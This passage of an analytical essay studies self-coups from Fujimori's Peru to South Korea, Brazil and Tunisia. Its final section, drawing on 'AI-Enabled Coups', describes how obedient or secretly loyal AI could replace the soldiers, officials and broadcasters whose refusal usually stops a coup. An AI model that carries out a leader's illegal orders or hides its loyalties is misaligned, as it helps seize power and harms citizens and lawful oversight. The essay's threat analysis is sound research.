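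The officers had their own reasons to help. Some had drafted a plan for a military government in the late 1980s, and many resented the legal limits on how they fought the insurgents. Mauceri calls the military the cornerstone of a coalition that also included economists in the government, foreign lenders and Peruvian business. All these groups wanted a stronger state, free-market policies and harsh measures against Shining Path. They did not necessarily all want Congress closed, and the lenders reacted badly when it was.

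### The night of 5 April

Late on Sunday, 5 April 1992, Fujimori announced on television that he was "temporarily dissolving" Congress and reorganising the judiciary. Troops with tanks occupied the legislature and the Palace of Justice. They held the presiding officers of both chambers under house arrest and detained other politicians and the journalist Gustavo Gorriti. García, by then a senator, escaped and later received asylum in Colombia.

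Soldiers also entered newspaper and magazine offices and radio and television stations, and stayed for about forty hours. Editors could publish only under military supervision and could not print the word "coup". When a group of senators tried to hold a session, the security forces tear-gassed them. The prime minister, Alfonso de los Heros, and the agriculture minister resigned, but the rest of the cabinet stayed.

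The courts could have ordered the detainees' release, but only if someone could reach a judge. Security forces twice stopped García's wife, Pilar Nores, from filing a petition on his behalf, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*.

### Decree Law 25418 and the purge of the courts

Peru's 1979 constitution let a president dissolve the Chamber of Deputies only after it had brought down three cabinets, which it had not done. He could not dissolve the Senate at all. Two days after his broadcast, Fujimori published Decree Law 25418 to get around these limits. Article 4 dissolved Congress, and Article 5 let the executive make laws by decree. Article 6 kept Peru's treaties and contracts in force, which would have reassured foreign lenders. The last article suspended any part of the constitution and any other law that conflicted with the decree.

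A president's decree cannot suspend the constitution, because only the constitution gives the decree legal force. But Fujimori's decree was probably still useful in practice. A treasury official asked to pay the soldiers, or a police officer told to keep a senator out of the building, could now cite a numbered law.

A court could have struck the decree down in a few pages, so Fujimori moved quickly against the judges.

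- On 8 April he suspended most of the courts and the public prosecutors for ten working days and removed the comptroller general, who audited the government.
- On 9 April he dismissed 13 Supreme Court justices, all eight members of the constitutional court, and the councils that helped select judges.
- On 23 April he dismissed another 130 judges and prosecutors.
- On 25 April he appointed 13 provisional justices to the Supreme Court.
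- On 28 April he barred the dismissed justices from challenging their removal in court.

The purge later reached people with much less power. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the government dismissed 1,117 employees of Congress in December 1992. Government decrees prevented them from challenging their dismissals in court, and a later government commission judged 760 of the dismissals irregular.

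### San Román's legal title

San Román was abroad on 5 April, and nobody had told him of the plan. Later that month members of the closed Congress met, used their constitutional power to remove Fujimori, and swore San Román in. He had by far the better legal claim to the presidency. Former president Fernando Belaúnde supported him, and the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who had lost the 1990 election to Fujimori, called for a civil insurrection.

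None of this gave San Román control of anything. General Hermoza would not carry out his orders to the army, and soldiers would not let a finance minister he appointed into the building. People normally use a legal title to decide whom to obey, but in April 1992 those with weapons, money and transmitters had already decided to obey Fujimori. Officials who might have preferred San Román also had to consider how many others would join them, which was hard to find out with the newsrooms closed.

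The illegality of Fujimori's self-coup later helped people to resist him and eventually to punish his helpers, but it did not stop him from ruling. On 13 November 1992, a group of officers under General Jaime Salinas Sedó tried to overthrow him, saying that they meant to restore constitutional government. They failed, and the government jailed them. In 2007, Peru's Supreme Court sentenced ten former officials for their part in the self-coup.

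### Public support and foreign pressure

Most Peruvians seem to have approved of the self-coup. The traditional parties and the courts were deeply unpopular, and in a poll by the firm Apoyo, 71% supported closing Congress and 89% supported restructuring the judiciary. Apoyo conducted the poll within days of the military occupying newsrooms, so these figures deserve some caution. But Fujimori's approval rating stayed above 60% until mid-1993, long after the soldiers had left, which suggests that the support was real.

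Foreign governments were less supportive. The United States, Germany and Spain suspended aid, Venezuela broke off relations, and international lenders delayed loans. Fujimori was vulnerable because his economic programme depended on new credit. In late 1991 the Inter-American Development Bank had announced a $220 million loan for Peru's roads, its largest to the country in nearly a decade.

On 13 April the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body of governments, called for the immediate return of democratic institutions, and it sent two missions to Lima. On 18 May Fujimori told OAS foreign ministers meeting in the Bahamas that he would hold elections for a new congress with the power to rewrite the constitution. By then the United States had recognised him as Peru's legitimate leader. The pressure probably made him restore an elected legislature sooner than he wanted, but it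 did not bring back the Congress he had closed or the judges he had dismissed.

In September, police captured Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán. The government presented this as proof that its methods worked, although the detectives who found him used patient surveillance and belonged to a unit formed before the self-coup.

### The constituent congress and the 1993 constitution

Peruvians elected the Democratic Constituent Congress on 22 November 1992, nine days after the officers' failed plot. Two of the largest established parties boycotted the vote, and Fujimori's supporters won 44 of the 80 seats. The elected congress then approved the decrees that Fujimori had imposed by force. In January 1993 it passed a law declaring the 1979 constitution in force again, but with an exception for those decrees, according to Wrape in *Dismissed Congressional Employees (Aguado Alfaro et. al.) v.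 Peru*.

Voters narrowly ratified a new constitution in October 1993. It replaced the two chambers of Congress with one and let a president serve two terms in a row, which the old constitution had forbidden. Fujimori won re-election in 1995. Cameron's *Self-Coups* notes that Fujimori claimed to be making democracy more direct and efficient rather than destroying it.

From then on Fujimori relied more on executive aggrandizement. In August 1996 his majority in Congress passed a law interpreting the two-term limit to let him run a third time. Three members of the constitutional court held that the law could not apply to him, and Congress dismissed them in 1997. The self-coup had made this much easier, because he could now control the legislature without tanks.

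### What Montesinos paid for judges, legislators and television

By the late 1990s Montesinos was bribing people in almost every institution that could have checked the president. He kept receipts, made some recipients sign contracts, and filmed the payments so that nobody could betray him without ruining themselves too. McMillan and Zoido used these records to compare the bribes each group received. Their figures cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos's main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

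| Who received the money | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000, partly a guess |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million |

Montesinos paid more than five times as much for television as for judges and legislators together. He paid the owners of Channel 2 $500,000 a month to let him review each day's news before broadcast and to show nothing about politics without his written approval. At a meeting in 1999, an air force general, Elesván Bello, told him and several television executives, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything."

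McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. They argue that channel owners could charge large bribes mainly because Montesinos had to buy every popular channel, since a single one could broadcast a scandal to millions of people. He needed only some of the legislators and judges, so if one legislator asked for too much, he could find another. In 2000 Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos bought twelve legislators and paid five others to stay in their own parties as informants.

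Their other reason is that broadcasts help citizens act together. Someone who learns that the government is corrupt has little reason to protest alone. When millions see the same broadcast, each viewer knows that the others have seen it too, so protest becomes less risky. Judges and legislators also depend on publicity, since an honest judge can do little to expose a corrupt one if no channel will report the corruption.

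The bribes are good evidence that television was worth at least $3 million a month to Montesinos, but weaker evidence that courts and legislatures mattered less. Judges accepted small bribes partly because Fujimori had already made them weak. By 1997, 73% of them had only provisional appointments, and the government could dismiss them. Television channel owners were also much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have swayed them.

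The biggest gap in the comparison is the army. Montesinos controlled promotions and rewarded officers mainly with those, so the records show no price for their loyalty. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. On the night of 5 April 1992 the army mattered more than television, because soldiers could take over television stations.

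### The fall of the government in 2000

Fujimori won a third term in May 2000, in an election widely regarded as rigged. On 14 September an opposition legislator played a video at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change parties. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office.

Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the tape repeatedly. Activists put up large screens in the streets so that non-subscribers could watch. The bribed channels then began to show it too, perhaps because too many viewers already knew about it. In November Fujimori flew to Japan and resigned by fax.

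Television was only one of the causes. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2% a year since 1998, and people had already protested in the streets over the rigged election. McMillan and Zoido point out that Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived the release of equally damaging recordings at about the same time.

Congress, where the opposition had regained control, refused Fujimori's resignation, declared the presidency vacant and made its speaker, Valentín Paniagua, president. Paniagua's claim to the office, like San Román's in 1992, rested on a congressional vote to remove Fujimori. This time soldiers and officials obeyed the new president, since Fujimori was in Tokyo, Montesinos was in hiding, and nobody was left to reward them for refusing.

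### The people Fujimori needed

Fujimori's self-coup shows that an elected president with a small minority in Congress can close it overnight and rule for eight more years, and that a rival with a lawful claim to the presidency may be unable to stop him. This case alone cannot show which sources of support he needed, because in 1992 he had nearly all of them at once. Nobody knows whether he would have survived if the army had backed him but the public had opposed him. Comparing his case with failed self-coups helps. Pedro Castillo tried to close Peru's Congress in 2022 without the army's support and was under arrest within hours.

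Peru was also an unusually easy place to attempt a self-coup. Its democracy was only twelve years old, and the congressional inquiry published as CIDEF's *Contexto de la corrupción que afectó el Estado peruano* (2002) blamed fragile institutions for letting a corrupt group take over the state. More people might have refused to cooperate in a country with trusted courts and stable prices.

Members of the following groups helped Fujimori or chose not to resist him. If many people in any one group had refused, his task would probably have been harder.

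- Military commanders, above all General Hermoza, sent out the troops and ignored San Román.
- Soldiers and police officers occupied buildings, detained politicians and kept legislators and petitioners out.
- Montesinos and his intelligence officers chose loyal commanders and watched for disloyal ones.
- Most ministers stayed in the cabinet, and civil servants went on collecting taxes and paying salaries.
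- New judges and prosecutors took the places of those he had dismissed.
- Editors and broadcasters worked under military supervision in 1992, and several television owners later sold him control of their news.
- Business leaders and economists kept supporting his programme and gave it credibility abroad.
- Foreign governments and lenders criticised him, but most of them resumed normal relations.
- Millions of citizens approved or stayed at home, and enough of them voted for his candidates in November 1992 to give him a majority.

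## Why other self-coups succeeded or failed

Fujimori had nearly every kind of help in 1992, so leaders who began with less help are a better guide to what a self-coup requires. Political scientists have compiled several lists of self-coups, which differ on how many there have been and how often they succeed.

### Counting self-coups

Arthur Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) counts 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022. To qualify, an event had to be sudden and illegal, and the sitting leader had to take a direct part. These criteria exclude ordinary coups and most executive aggrandizement, though Goldsmith accepts that the categories overlap. He started from eight existing datasets, which disagreed even on where and when self-coups had happened. He rejected another 90 candidates that did not meet his criteria.

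His total almost matches the estimate of 148 attempts since 1946 that *The Washington Post* published in January 2021, but two lists of similar length can contain different events.

Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, instead counts "autocoups", defined as extensions of a leader's time in office beyond its original limit by extra-constitutional means. Zhu found 83 of them between 1945 and 2023, 30 in democracies. A president who closes the legislature but leaves office on time does not count, so Fujimori enters the data only with the 1993 constitution, which let him run again. Zhu began with a list of 279 "incumbent takeovers" and dropped 229 because the leaders had gained power without extending their time in office. But Zhu also includes a case few people would call a self-coup, in which Fernando Henrique Cardoso won a constitutional amendment allowing Brazilian presidents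 a second term, served that term and left office.

General coup datasets are little help. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list many researchers use, left out one event because the chief executive remained in office, and the same rule would exclude every successful self-coup.

### Success rates and the selection problem

Two other counts give success rates for elected leaders. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, recoded a University of Illinois dataset and sorted the cases by type of government. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who help compile the Colpus dataset of coups, described their own figures in Asia Times in December 2024.

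| Dataset | Type of government | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Dictatorships | 21 | 18 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Presidential democracies | 7 | 2 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Parliamentary democracies | 2 | 2 |
| Chin and Wright, 1945–2024 | Democratically elected leaders | 46 | More than four in five |
| Zhu, 1945–2023 | All types | 83 | 64 |

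Elected leaders succeeded in four of nine attempts in the first dataset and at least 37 of 46 in the second. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counts. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only cases in which the leader used force or threats against another branch of government. Chin and Wright also include attacks on opposition parties and interference in elections. These are more common in their data than declarations of emergency and may be easier to get away with. The first dataset is also so small that reclassifying one failure as a success would raise its success rate by 11 percentage points.

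Success also varied by method in Zhu's data. All ten leaders who tried to abolish term limits succeeded, but at most one of the few who refused to accept an election defeat did. Zhu concludes that success depends more on whether the leader already controls the courts, the legislature and the security forces than on how badly the leader breaks the constitution.

These rates overstate a randomly chosen president's chance of success, because leaders mostly try when they expect to win. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes the same point about ordinary coups, which are rare but often succeed, a sign that plotters act when their chances are good. Suppose 100 presidents would like to close their legislatures. Twenty have loyal generals and a 90% chance of success, and the other 80 have a 10% chance. If only those 20 try, about 18 succeed, and the recorded success rate is 90%. If all 100 tried,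 about 26 would succeed.

Self-coups can therefore have a high success rate even if most countries have strong legislatures and courts. The most effective safeguards may not show up in the data, because they deter leaders from trying. Failed attempts tend to come from leaders who misjudged their support or were desperate. Anything that made more leaders confident of winning, as command of a superintelligence might, would increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeeded.

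### Guatemala in 1993 and Peru in 2022

On 25 May 1993, Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, tried to copy Fujimori. He was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. He suspended much of the constitution, announced that he was dissolving Congress and the Supreme Court, and sent police to detain his opponents. One of them, the human rights ombudsman Ramiro de León Carpio, escaped over the rooftops.

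The army supported Serrano at first, but other institutions resisted. The electoral tribunal refused his order to organise a vote for a new constituent assembly. Within a day, the Constitutional Court declared his decrees void. Newspapers defied the censors, the United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade privileges, and business leaders turned against him. The court then asked the security forces to enforce its ruling. On 1 June, a week after the announcement, the army withdrew its support and Serrano left office. The vice president tried to succeed him, but the court ruled him ineligible, and on 5 June Congress elected de León Carpio. Serrano went into exile in Panama, which refused to extradite him.

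Pedro Castillo's attempted self-coup in Peru failed in about two hours. Congress planned to vote on his impeachment on the afternoon of 7 December 2022, and his opponents may not have had the two-thirds majority they needed. Shortly before noon, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, reorganising the courts and ruling by decree. The police chief, Raúl Alfaro, later said that Castillo had phoned and told him to close Congress and arrest the attorney general, but Alfaro did neither. The armed forces and the police issued a joint statement refusing to support any breach of the constitution, and ministers resigned one after another.

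Congress brought its session forward and removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6. He set off for the Mexican embassy, but his own police escort arrested him on the way. Vice President Dina Boluarte took the oath of office that afternoon. In November 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced Castillo to about eleven and a half years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

Peruvian presidents Fujimori and Castillo both faced a hostile Congress and announced nearly the same measures. But Fujimori had spent 20 months putting friendly officers in charge before his announcement, while Castillo seems to have found out whether the generals would obey him only after his broadcast.

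### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol had the support of some of the army when he declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The opposition controlled the National Assembly at the time. His decree in effect banned all political activity, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), and he sent troops to keep members out of the Assembly building. But the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could get inside to vote.

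Several people slowed the operation or refused to take part. Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, which he did not do. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that an officer read him a list of politicians to track down and that he stopped writing the names partway through. Meanwhile, lawmakers climbed the fence, staff piled furniture against the doors, and citizens crowded around the soldiers.

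The Assembly voted to end martial law just after 1:00 a.m., and Yoon backed down on television at about 4:30, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. All 190 members present voted in favor, including 18 of the 108 from Yoon's party, Chin and Wright report. 38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) notes that parts of the military supported Yoon while others undermined him, but gives most weight to the Assembly meeting before the soldiers could stop it. The self-coup could easily have succeeded if the helicopters had arrived on time.

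The Constitutional Court unanimously upheld Yoon's impeachment on 4 April 2025, according to GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg. In February 2026 a district court sentenced him to life imprisonment after finding that he had illegally tried to seize the Assembly and arrest politicians using soldiers and police, according to AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). The appeal court will rule on that judgment on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked it for the death penalty, EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court has already upheld a separate sentence, partly for using his bodyguards to resist arrest, and that sentence is final, according to KLKN-TV's *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

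In another case, on 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut Yoon's prison sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. It found that he wanted to provoke the North to create a pretext for martial law, and that he believed he could use his authority as commander in chief "for political gains", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The crews who flew the drones could have seen the order as ordinary defence against a foreign threat.

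### The Bolsonaro plot in Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. In December, while still president, he showed the heads of the armed services a draft decree that would have let him overturn the result. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, testified that the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered Bolsonaro his troops. Baptista and the army's commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, refused to take part. Baptista also testified that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him.

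Bolsonaro never signed the decree. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, apparently hoping the army would step in. Police cleared the buildings the same day and arrested more than a thousand people. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years.

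He is serving the sentence under house arrest, and it may be shortened. In May 2026 Congress changed how judges calculate sentences for coup offences, and on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold the change. Voting stays open until 15 December, according to Petrov's *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts* (2026). The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much less time he will serve.

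Brazil shows how datasets can miss self-coups that are stopped in private. The legislature and the courts did not stop the plot in December because they did not know about it. Two officers refused in private meetings, and what might have become a self-coup remained a conspiracy. The Cline Center, the Illinois group whose data Pion-Berlin and colleagues used, moved a Brazilian event from its list of attempts to its list of conspiracies. If other generals have refused as quietly and nobody has talked, no dataset includes their cases.

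### Tunisia, 2021

President Kais Saied of Tunisia carried out a successful self-coup on the night of 25 July 2021. After a day of protests against the government, he appeared on television with military and security commanders. He dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and removed its members' immunity from prosecution. He cited an emergency article of the constitution, although that article required parliament to stay in session.

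Soldiers surrounded Tunisia's parliament, and when the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, arrived before dawn, they refused to let him in. Few people answered his call to protest, while crowds elsewhere celebrated the president's suspension of parliament. The prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, said he would hand over power to whomever the president chose. Tunisia had no constitutional court to rule on the suspension because its politicians had failed for years to agree on the judges.

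Saied then extended his power in stages. He gave himself the power to legislate by decree in September 2021 and replaced the council that oversaw the judges the following February. In March 2022, eight months after the suspension, members of parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. That June he dismissed 57 judges, and in July voters approved his new constitution on a turnout of about 30%. Chin and Wright noted that he was still in power more than three years after the seizure. His opponents went to prison, and in November 2025 an appeal court gave some of them up to 45 years for conspiring against the state.

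South Korea's National Assembly met within three hours of the president's declaration of martial law in 2024, while Tunisia's parliament took eight months to meet and vote after the president suspended it in 2021. By then, Tunisian officials had long since concluded that the president was in charge.

### Singh's account of coups as coordination

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups based partly on interviews with participants in Ghana, offers an explanation of why that matters so much. Singh argues that a coup is mostly a coordination problem, whereas common views treat it as a battle, which the side with more force wins, or as an election, in which officers back the side they prefer. Officers want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

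Suppose 100 colonels would all prefer the legislature to survive, but none wants to go to prison for backing the losing side. Each will obey the president only if the self-coup seems at least 60% likely to succeed. If they all think it is 55% likely, they all refuse and it fails. If a confident broadcast raises their estimate to 65%, they all obey and it succeeds, even though they would still prefer the legislature to survive.

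On this account, plotters seize broadcasting stations mainly to make success look inevitable. A broadcast matters, as the video of Montesinos's bribe did, because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Singh found that coups by the most senior officers succeed most often, partly because generals can call meetings and speak for the whole army. A head of government has even greater advantages, since a president can appear on every channel at once and issue orders through the normal chain of command.

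The theory fits several of these cases well. Saied appeared on television seated among his commanders, so junior officers could see that the senior ones had agreed. Castillo spoke alone, and the armed forces soon publicly contradicted him. The soldiers in Seoul had enough force to clear the chamber, but millions watched the Assembly vote live, and the vote made the president look like the loser.

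It is less clear that the theory explains why the first people refuse. Kwak, Alfaro and the two Brazilian commanders acted before anyone could be sure who would win. They may have expected the attempt to fail or thought it was wrong. Their testimony cannot settle this, since anyone who refused an illegal order has good reason to say afterwards that they acted on principle. Moreover, the soldiers Singh studied were trying to remove a government. In a self-coup, an officer who carries on as usual is obeying the president, which probably makes refusal harder.

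### How much the security forces decide

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. In the democracies they compare, presidents who succeeded in shutting down other branches of government, as in Peru, Uruguay and Pakistan, had the army's support, while those who failed in Guatemala, Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia did not. According to GIGA, scholars agree that a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces.

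There is strong evidence that a self-coup needs military support to succeed, but that support is not always sufficient. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador walked into the legislature with about 50 armed soldiers and police officers and gave its members a week to approve a loan. The army backed him, but he withdrew the threat after the Supreme Court ruled against him. A year later his party won a large majority, and the new legislature dismissed the court's constitutional judges on its first day. Chin and Wright also think open military support helps but is not always decisive, and they attribute most failures to defections by party leaders as well as officers.

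The order of events also makes the army's role hard to isolate. In Ecuador in 2005, Congress voted to remove President Lucio Gutiérrez before the military abandoned him, and in Guatemala the Constitutional Court ruled a week before the army acted. The generals may have decided the outcome, or they may have seen that the president was losing and joined the other side, as Singh would expect. Either way, a count of self-coups would record only that the president lacked military support.

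Evidence is scarcest for rich, long-established democracies. The main case is the United States, where Donald Trump tried to overturn his election defeat and his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Pion-Berlin and colleagues classify this as a failed self-coup. They found no evidence that the military backed the attack, and the National Guard helped end it. South Korea is also rich, but it has been a democracy only since 1987.

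Chin and Wright suggest that long experience of democracy builds habits and institutions that make self-coups rare. That is plausible, but two failed attempts are weak evidence that such countries are safe. Even if a self-coup in a rich democracy had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail one time in four.

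## How obedient machines replace the people a self-coup needs

Every leader in those datasets depended on other people, and most of the failed attempts collapsed because some of those people refused to cooperate. An obedient superintelligence could do much of their work and would not refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could let one person seize a country, even an established democracy, with little or no human help.

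Soldiers, officials and workers have some power even over a dictator, because they can stop working. They would lose most of that power if AI could do their jobs.

### Singular loyalty, exclusive access and secret loyalty

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier, one of which is to replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to the leader. A leader has to earn and keep people's loyalty, as Montesinos did for Fujimori with promotions and bribes. A machine built to obey the president needs neither, and it will not warn a journalist or a judge about the president's orders. After a seizure of power, strikes would achieve less because machines could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even the people who helped carry out the coup.

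Exclusive access means that one person or a small group can use AI far stronger than anyone else's, which gives a leader better advice than any opponent has. A president in a dispute with the legislature could have thousands of copies of an expert-level AI working on legal arguments and political strategy, while the legislature had a few dozen lawyers and a weaker system. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two stages. Rising costs may leave only a few projects able to build the strongest AI, and those projects may then restrict its most dangerous abilities to a few senior people. A head of government could demand to be one of those people, citing national security.

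For a head of government, singular loyalty is probably more dangerous than exclusive access. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told podcast host Daniel Filan that a president whose military robots all obeyed him would not need a brilliant strategy. He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough, and thought a leader would mainly use it to get advice on how to have loyal machines adopted.

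Secret loyalty means that a machine appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. It would be most useful to a company executive or a foreign government. A president needs it less, because a president can ask for obedience openly.

### Why a well-meaning leader might ask for loyal machines

A president's request for obedient military machines could sound reasonable. The president is commander in chief, and today's military AI follows instructions while its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. A president who wanted robot soldiers to work the same way could accurately call this existing practice.

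Davidson and colleagues imagine this happening during a confrontation with a rival power. The armed forces are rushing to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. None of these people needs to be planning a coup. The gap might go unnoticed until a president gave an illegal order and the robots carried it out.

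In civilian agencies, the argument for obedient machines would be efficiency. A president who had promised to halve the wait for disability payments would have good reason to want software that immediately applied the new policy in every office, and voters might well approve.

It is also hard to say what a less obedient machine should do. It would need a way to decide what to do when a court and the president disagreed about the law, or when it had too little information to judge an order. Generals could fairly object to a weapon that might refuse a lawful order in battle because it had misunderstood the facts.

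The report does not present singular loyalty as the default. It predicts strong pressure for government systems to follow the law, since many people will examine them before they are used. But it warns that a war or another emergency could cut that examination short.

A government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can also switch to another. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. This suggests that one company's refusal would protect a country only if the other companies refused too, although the dispute was about particular uses and is not evidence that anyone wanted machines loyal to the president.

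### The estimate of one million to ten billion copies

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI that thinks as well as a human expert.

1. The research group Epoch AI projects that the company could have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes that it spends 40% of its capacity on useful work. Multiplying these gives 8 × 10²² operations a second, which the authors round to 10²³.
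2. A separate estimate puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second.
3. Dividing 10²³ by 10¹⁷ gives 1 million copies, and dividing it by 10¹³ gives 10 billion.

A copy could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American worker does. The copies could therefore do the work of about 5 million to 50 billion people. Even the low end exceeds the US government's civilian workforce of nearly three million.

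The estimate depends on some large assumptions, most importantly that AI will get as much thinking out of each operation as a brain does. It also assumes that the company uses every chip to run copies and none to train new models or serve paying customers. A president who could use only 1% of the company's computing power would have between 50,000 and 500 million workers. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The paper treats the upper end as more likely, partly because recent progress in AI suggests that human-level thinking needs relatively little computation.

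These estimates also cover only mental work. Five million copies could answer every letter to the tax office, but they could not physically stop a legislator from entering the chamber.

### Which people a machine could replace

Fujimori's cooperators ranged from generals to television owners, and a superintelligence would replace some of these groups much more easily than others.

| Group | What a leader needs from it | Whether an obedient superintelligence could provide it |
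|---|---|---|
| Advisers and analysts | Plans and information | Yes, with computing power alone |
| Civil servants | Taxes collected, salaries paid, instructions passed on | Mostly, once the agencies' work runs through its software |
| Soldiers and police | Force, or a believable threat of it | Only with robots, drones or other equipment |
| Workers and businesses | Goods, services and tax revenue | Partly at first, and more as robots spread |
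| Broadcasters | A message that the public sees and believes | It could produce the message but not guarantee the belief |
| Judges | Rulings that people accept as law | It could write a ruling but not make people accept it |

Replacing the labour of the last two groups would not be enough, because what they provide depends on other people's opinions. But a leader with obedient machines might need it less. A court's ruling restrains a president mainly because officials, police officers and soldiers act on it. If machines did most of those jobs and obeyed the president, fewer people could act on a ruling.

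### A toy model of five groups

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of groups could matter. Suppose a self-coup needs the help of soldiers, police, civil servants, judges and broadcasters, and any one of these groups can ruin the attempt by refusing. If each group independently has a 70% chance of helping, the chance that all five help is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If obedient machines replace the soldiers, police and civil servants, only the judges and broadcasters can still refuse, and the chance that both help is 0.7², or 49%.

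The groups would not decide independently. Soldiers try to guess what other soldiers will do, as Singh found, and judges and broadcasters watch the soldiers. If all five groups always made the same choice, the chance of success would be 70% with or without the machines. Their actual behavior is probably between full independence and full agreement, so the middle row of this table assumes they decide together half the time and independently the other half.

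| How the groups decide | Chance of success with five human groups | Chance with two human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 17% | 49% |
| Together half the time | 43% | 60% |
| Always together | 70% | 70% |

Assuming independence therefore makes an ordinary self-coup look harder than it is and exaggerates how much the machines would help. In the middle row, the machines add about 16 percentage points, rather than the 32 calculated by assuming independence.

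But the table may also understate the machines' usefulness, because it keeps each remaining group's chance of helping at 70%. Judges and broadcasters might give up more easily if they knew that the army could not refuse. If each group's chance of helping rose to 90%, and they decided independently, the attempt would succeed 81% of the time. Their chance of helping could also fall, for example if the sight of robots in the streets frightened broadcasters into resisting.

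The model is also too strict in treating every group as essential. Bolsonaro's plot collapsed after two commanders refused, but Fujimori carried on after two ministers resigned. The model is still useful for showing that a leader can gain a great deal without replacing everyone, especially if the machines replace the people whom everyone else is watching.

A leader might gain nearly as much from replacing most of a group as from replacing all of it. Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people now do work that used to take 2,000. If each analyst independently had a 1% chance of exposing an illegal order, somebody in a group of 2,000 would almost certainly expose it, but the chance in a group of 20 would be about 18%. A leader could also choose 20 people for their loyalty much more easily than 2,000.

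### Rozenshtein's presidential oracle

When Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952, Harry Truman predicted that the former general would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein uses the story to argue that mainly practical limits have always kept presidents from controlling the executive branch. It has about 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, and a president has time to form a view on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Employees settle everything else, and they may delay an instruction, misread it, or not know what the president wants. *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss more of the officials who run agencies, but the president still has to find out what those agencies are doing.

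Rozenshtein thinks AI could make this control practical, even without superintelligence. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to check their decisions with it. If the Environmental Protection Agency drafted a rule on wetlands permits, the model would compare it with the president's energy policy. From time to time, White House staff would show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct any mistakes. He calls the model "TrumpGPT" in his lecture and an "oracle" in his conversation with Goldsmith.

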